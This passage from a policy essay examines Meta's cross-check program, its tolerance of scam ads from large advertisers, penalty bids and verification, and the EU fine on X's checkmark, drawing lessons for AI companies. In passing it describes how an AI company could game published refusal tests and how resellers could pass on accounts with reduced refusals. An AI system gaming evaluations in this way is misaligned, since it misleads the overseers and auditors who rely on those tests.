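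The lists did not match that purpose very well. Meta had no comprehensive way to find the journalists and human rights defenders who needed protection, but it had clear criteria for businesses, including a specific amount of spending or revenue. It also considered how senior an executive would have to handle the complaint if it made a mistake. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but supplied 42% of the posts that went through this review. Meta told the Board that it listed business partners to avoid the economic and reputational damage of wrongly deleting their posts.

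In late 2021 Meta added a second route, in which software selects posts for review based largely on their content. The table compares the two routes.

| | Posts from listed accounts | Posts selected by software |
|---|---|---|
| While waiting for review | Stayed up | Stayed up |
| If reviewers were too busy | Stayed up until someone reviewed them | Came down after two to four days |
| Share that reviewers found acceptable | 30% to 90%, depending on the period | 70% to 80% |

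Meta guaranteed review of flagged posts from the listed accounts, even in periods when most of those posts broke the rules. It reviewed other flagged posts only when it had spare capacity, although a majority of them consistently followed the rules.

Meta took more than five days on average to decide on posts from listed accounts, and about 12 days for posts from the United States. One post waited 222 days. Meta told the Board that it had rated the posts with long waits low in severity. But a video that was not rated low in severity also stayed up for over a day and received 56 million views. In it, the Brazilian footballer Neymar showed intimate images of another person without consent. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It then removed the video but did not disable his account, though that was its normal penalty. Meta later signed a streaming deal with Neymar, but this doesn't show that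 money was the reason for its leniency.

Meta also gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones, and it had no useful data on whether listed accounts received lighter penalties. Without this data, even Meta could not know how much of the system's effect was correcting mistakes rather than favouring listed accounts. AI companies that relax safeguards for large customers need to make the same comparison between tiers.

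### What Meta changed

In March 2023 Meta agreed to carry out 11 of the Oversight Board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part. It declined five and was still considering one. It promised to separate business accounts from those listed for human rights reasons, where possible. By mid-2023 Meta had cleared its backlog and cut the time to resolve 90% of new cases by 96%, according to the Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*.

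Meta refused to mark listed accounts publicly because it feared that attackers would target them and that people would exploit the system. That concern is reasonable for a dissident but weaker for a large advertiser. Meta also declined to publish how many views rule-breaking posts received while awaiting review, a figure that would have measured the harm done by the delays without identifying anyone.

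Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes a later plan to extend cross-check to more users. After consulting the Board, Meta invested further in a system that varies the number of reviews according to factors such as a post's reach and potential harm. Like Anthropic's retrained biology classifier, this system can reduce mistakes for people without special status.

Meta had meanwhile begun protecting advertisers based on how much they spent. Search Engine Land's *Meta gave special content moderation treatment to top advertisers* summarises a *Financial Times* report that, in 2023, Meta began sending ads from customers who spent more than $1,500 a day to human reviewers instead of moderating them automatically. Meta replied that the practice was public knowledge and did not give its biggest spenders free rein, according to GRIP's *Meta defends using “guardrails” to protect its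 high spending advertisers*. Meta's threshold comes to about $550,000 a year, compared with the $40,000 a year that Google once expected from customers with invoiced billing.

### Scam advertising and the cost of a wrongful ban

In late 2025 Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters published a series, since reproduced by The Pulitzer Prizes, based on internal Meta documents. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a better one.

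Meta's software estimates how likely an advertiser is to be committing fraud, and the company banned advertisers only if the estimate reached 95%. Let *L* be the loss from banning an honest advertiser and *H* the loss from leaving a fraudulent one in place. If the probability of fraud is *p*, a ban is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*. A threshold of 95% therefore implies that *L* is 19 times *H*. Meta was acting as if one wrongful ban were as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters alone, which is easier to understand if most of the harm from fraud falls on people outside the company. The ratio slightly overstates Meta's leniency, because the company had a milder penalty for suspects below the threshold.

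Meta also tolerated more from advertisers that spent more. It would not block a small advertiser until it had flagged the account for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. Reuters did not report a specific reply from Meta on this point. Part of the gap could reflect volume, since 500 strikes among a million ads is a much lower rate than eight among twenty. But Meta could have allowed for volume by limiting the proportion of bad ads, and 500 bad ads from a large advertiser may still reach far more victims than eight from a small one.

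According to one document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. The limit included revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake as well as from scams. Ads with a higher legal risk were bringing in $3.5 billion every six months. If the team had used the whole limit on those ads, and nobody else had bought the space, it could have removed about 4% of them.

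Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets give this some support, because the company planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods by far more than 0.15%, from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. However, another advertiser will often buy the space when Meta removes an ad, so scam revenue can fall a long way without much change in its total revenue. Even a soft limit would have given staff a reason to stop enforcing the rules when enforcement became expensive, however many scams were left.

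Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, but according to a document from November 2024, its revenue from the legally riskier ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy.

### How penalty bids work

Meta introduced "penalty bids" for suspected scammers below the 95% threshold, making them pay more to win the auctions that decide which ads people see. Reuters did not publish the formula, but a simplified auction shows the effect. Suppose a scammer would pay $10 to show an ad to a thousand people and an honest shop would pay $6. The highest bidder wins and pays just enough to beat the next bidder, so without a penalty the scammer wins and pays $6.

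If Meta makes the scammer pay 50% more than an honest bidder would, the scammer still wins but pays $9. With a 100% surcharge, the scammer would have to pay $12, more than its $10 bid, so the shop wins. The shop pays only $5 because the scammer's bid now counts for half. A small penalty therefore earns Meta more without removing the scam, and a penalty large enough to remove it earns Meta less.

Stone said that tests in the months after Meta introduced penalty bids showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower overall ad revenue. If so, Meta probably lost more revenue from the scammers who were priced out than it gained from those who stayed and paid more, and it was not using the bids simply to make a profit. But, as with any fee, the scammers who stayed were probably those who earned the most.

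Beijing Tengze Technology was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers. Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke Meta's rules on deceptive practices, and responded by charging it more. Given that evidence, a ban would have been a better response than a higher price. Meta later ended the relationship, but did not tell Reuters when.

If an AI company copied the idea by charging a higher rate to accounts that its classifiers often flag, it would have a reason to keep answering them. Anthropic's charge for requests that its biology classifier blocks is better in this respect, because the user pays but gets no answer.

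### The crackdown on ads from China

China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. In 2024 these companies brought Meta more than $18 billion. Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It created a special team, which cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year.

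According to a document from late 2024, Meta then asked the team to pause its work "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 banned ads had risen from 9% to about 16% of its revenue from China. At the 2024 level of sales, that increase is worth about $1.3 billion a year.

Stone said Meta had always meant the team to be temporary. He said Zuckerberg did not order its closure and told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by well over 50% in 15 months (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*). Both accounts may be accurate, because reports could have fallen worldwide while ads from China got worse. But user reports are a weak measure.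 Meta's own staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages, so some users may have stopped reporting scams.

Meta also let new Chinese advertising agencies onto its platforms around the time the team closed, so the closure may not explain all of the rise that followed. About half of the new agencies' advertising broke the rules, and Stone said Meta stopped admitting them again in late 2024. Still, the 9% shows what Meta could achieve when it tried. In February 2025 its managers gave up the goal of making Chinese ads as clean as those from elsewhere and aimed only to keep China's share of global harm from growing. Stone described this as a decision to focus on the most serious harms worldwide.

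Meta also protected its main Chinese agencies much as it protected listed accounts. If software flagged one of their ads, the ad kept running until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. In May 2025 staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. More than three quarters of that spending came from protected accounts. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled them, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million a month, and first checked that colleagues working on ad growth would not object. Stone said these figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

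Rob Leathern, who once ran Meta's work on the integrity of business customers, told Lazarus that a platform can measure each partner's violation rate and drop those that stay above a threshold. This rule would also solve the problem with counting strikes, because it would treat large and small partners alike.

Outsiders could pay for the agencies' protection. Horwitz approached smaller resellers and told them that the ads would break Meta's rules. Three opened accounts for $30 or less each, plus a share of the ad spending. Horwitz's ads, which asked whether people wanted to earn 10% a week, reached more than 20,000 users. Strangers could get AI accounts with reduced refusals in the same way, especially if approved customers are allowed to share them.

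### Identity checks as a paid extra

Meta could have made scammers easier to exclude by verifying every advertiser, as Google began to do in 2020. Meta's staff estimated that this would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of revenue, and the company decided not to do it unless a law required it. Stone said verification was "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of Meta's revenue now came from advertisers it considered verified.

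Managers also feared that verifying everybody would reduce sales of Meta's Verified for Business programme, which costs up to $349.99 a month and combines an identity check with a badge and better customer support. This is the incentive that the damaged-goods theory predicts. The documents don't show how much this fear mattered compared with the much larger cost of verification. No AI company is known to have recorded a similar concern about its refusals.

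Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Staff worked out that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit there, so Meta verified its advertisers. Taiwan's digital ministry reported that investment scam ads fell by 96%, though it had introduced other measures too. Meta's own tests found an immediate reduction of up to 29% in the places that required verification. But its systems then showed the blocked ads more often to people in other countries, which moved the harm there and recovered much of the revenue.

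In Japan, Meta tried to avoid a similar law by removing scam ads that regulators could find. Staff repeated the searches that people were running in Meta's public ad library and deleted the scams they found. Stone said this was not misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point about each ad, but after these deletions the search results no longer show how common scams are. AI companies could distort outside tests of their refusals in the same way, by fixing their models' answers to the published test questions and little else.

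By the end of 2025, Taiwan had fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations, the US Virgin Islands had sued it for allegedly profiting from scams, and the European Commission had formally asked how it managed the risk from scam ads. Meta's documents also mention a US Securities and Exchange Commission investigation into ads for financial scams. Meta said it strongly disagreed with the Virgin Islands' allegations.

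### X's paid checkmark

Before Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, a blue checkmark meant that the company had verified the identity behind an account. Under Musk, the company, later renamed X, began including the checkmark in a paid subscription. Anyone could then buy it without X verifying who they were (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*).

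The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, its first penalty under the Digital Services Act. According to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026), the Commission found that X's checkmark deceived users and exposed them to scams, including impersonation. The fine also covered a poor public archive of ads and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. It equals a year of $8 monthly subscriptions from roughly 1.4 million users.

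X appealed the Commission's decision to the EU's General Court in February 2026. It also met the deadline for proposing changes to the checkmark, according to Digital Watch's *EU reviews X compliance proposal under Digital Services Act*. MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports that in July the Commission accepted a separate plan on the ad archive and researchers' access, although its advisory board of national regulators had judged the plan inadequate overall. The appeal was still pending in late September, when the US Justice Department asked to support X. The Commission replied that it was ready to defend its decision, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

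The Commission objected to the checkmark because it misled people, not because X charged for it. X could have sold a badge marked "subscriber" without misleading anyone. For AI companies, the risk is that a label such as "verified" or "trusted" stays the same while the check behind it gets weaker. A cloud company or security vendor that relied on the label would then give access to people nobody had vetted. In January 2026, X required the same kind of subscription for Grok's public image tool, so a mark that had once shown identity came to control access to a harmful capability.

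### How selling reach differs from selling help

A scammer who advertises on Meta writes the ad and pays Meta to show it to people, so the harm grows with each view until Meta takes the ad down. An AI company would be selling the restricted help itself, and a single answer may be all an attacker needs. Meta's Cross-check program would therefore be much more dangerous if an AI company copied it directly, by answering its largest customers' requests before reviewing them. A safer version would hold back the answer until somebody had reviewed it. The customer would have to wait, but a fast second review could still correct false refusals.

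Meta earns money each time it shows a scam ad, while a dangerous request may bring an AI company only a few cents. The AI company has more to gain from keeping the account that sent it. Meta's lenience towards big advertisers and agencies is therefore a better guide to how AI companies might treat valuable customers who break the rules than to whether their models will refuse a particular question. Anthropic's 5% to 7% of revenue from rule-breaking customers is not far below the 10% Meta projected from scams and banned goods.

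An AI company that closes a large account may lose less than the revenue the account brought in. If the company is short of computing power, it can sell the freed capacity to someone else, much as Meta can sell an empty advertising space. A company with spare capacity would lose most of the revenue, so it would have a stronger reason to overlook violations.

Advertising is also far easier to observe than AI use. Millions of people see scam ads, victims complain about them, and anyone can search Meta's ad library. Yet the public learned of the 500 strikes and the 0.15% limit only from leaked documents. An AI company could set similar limits that would not show in its models' answers, since researchers who test refusals cannot see which accounts the company chose to keep open. The company could let an auditor compare how many confirmed violations per million requests it tolerates from large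 and small customers before closing their accounts.
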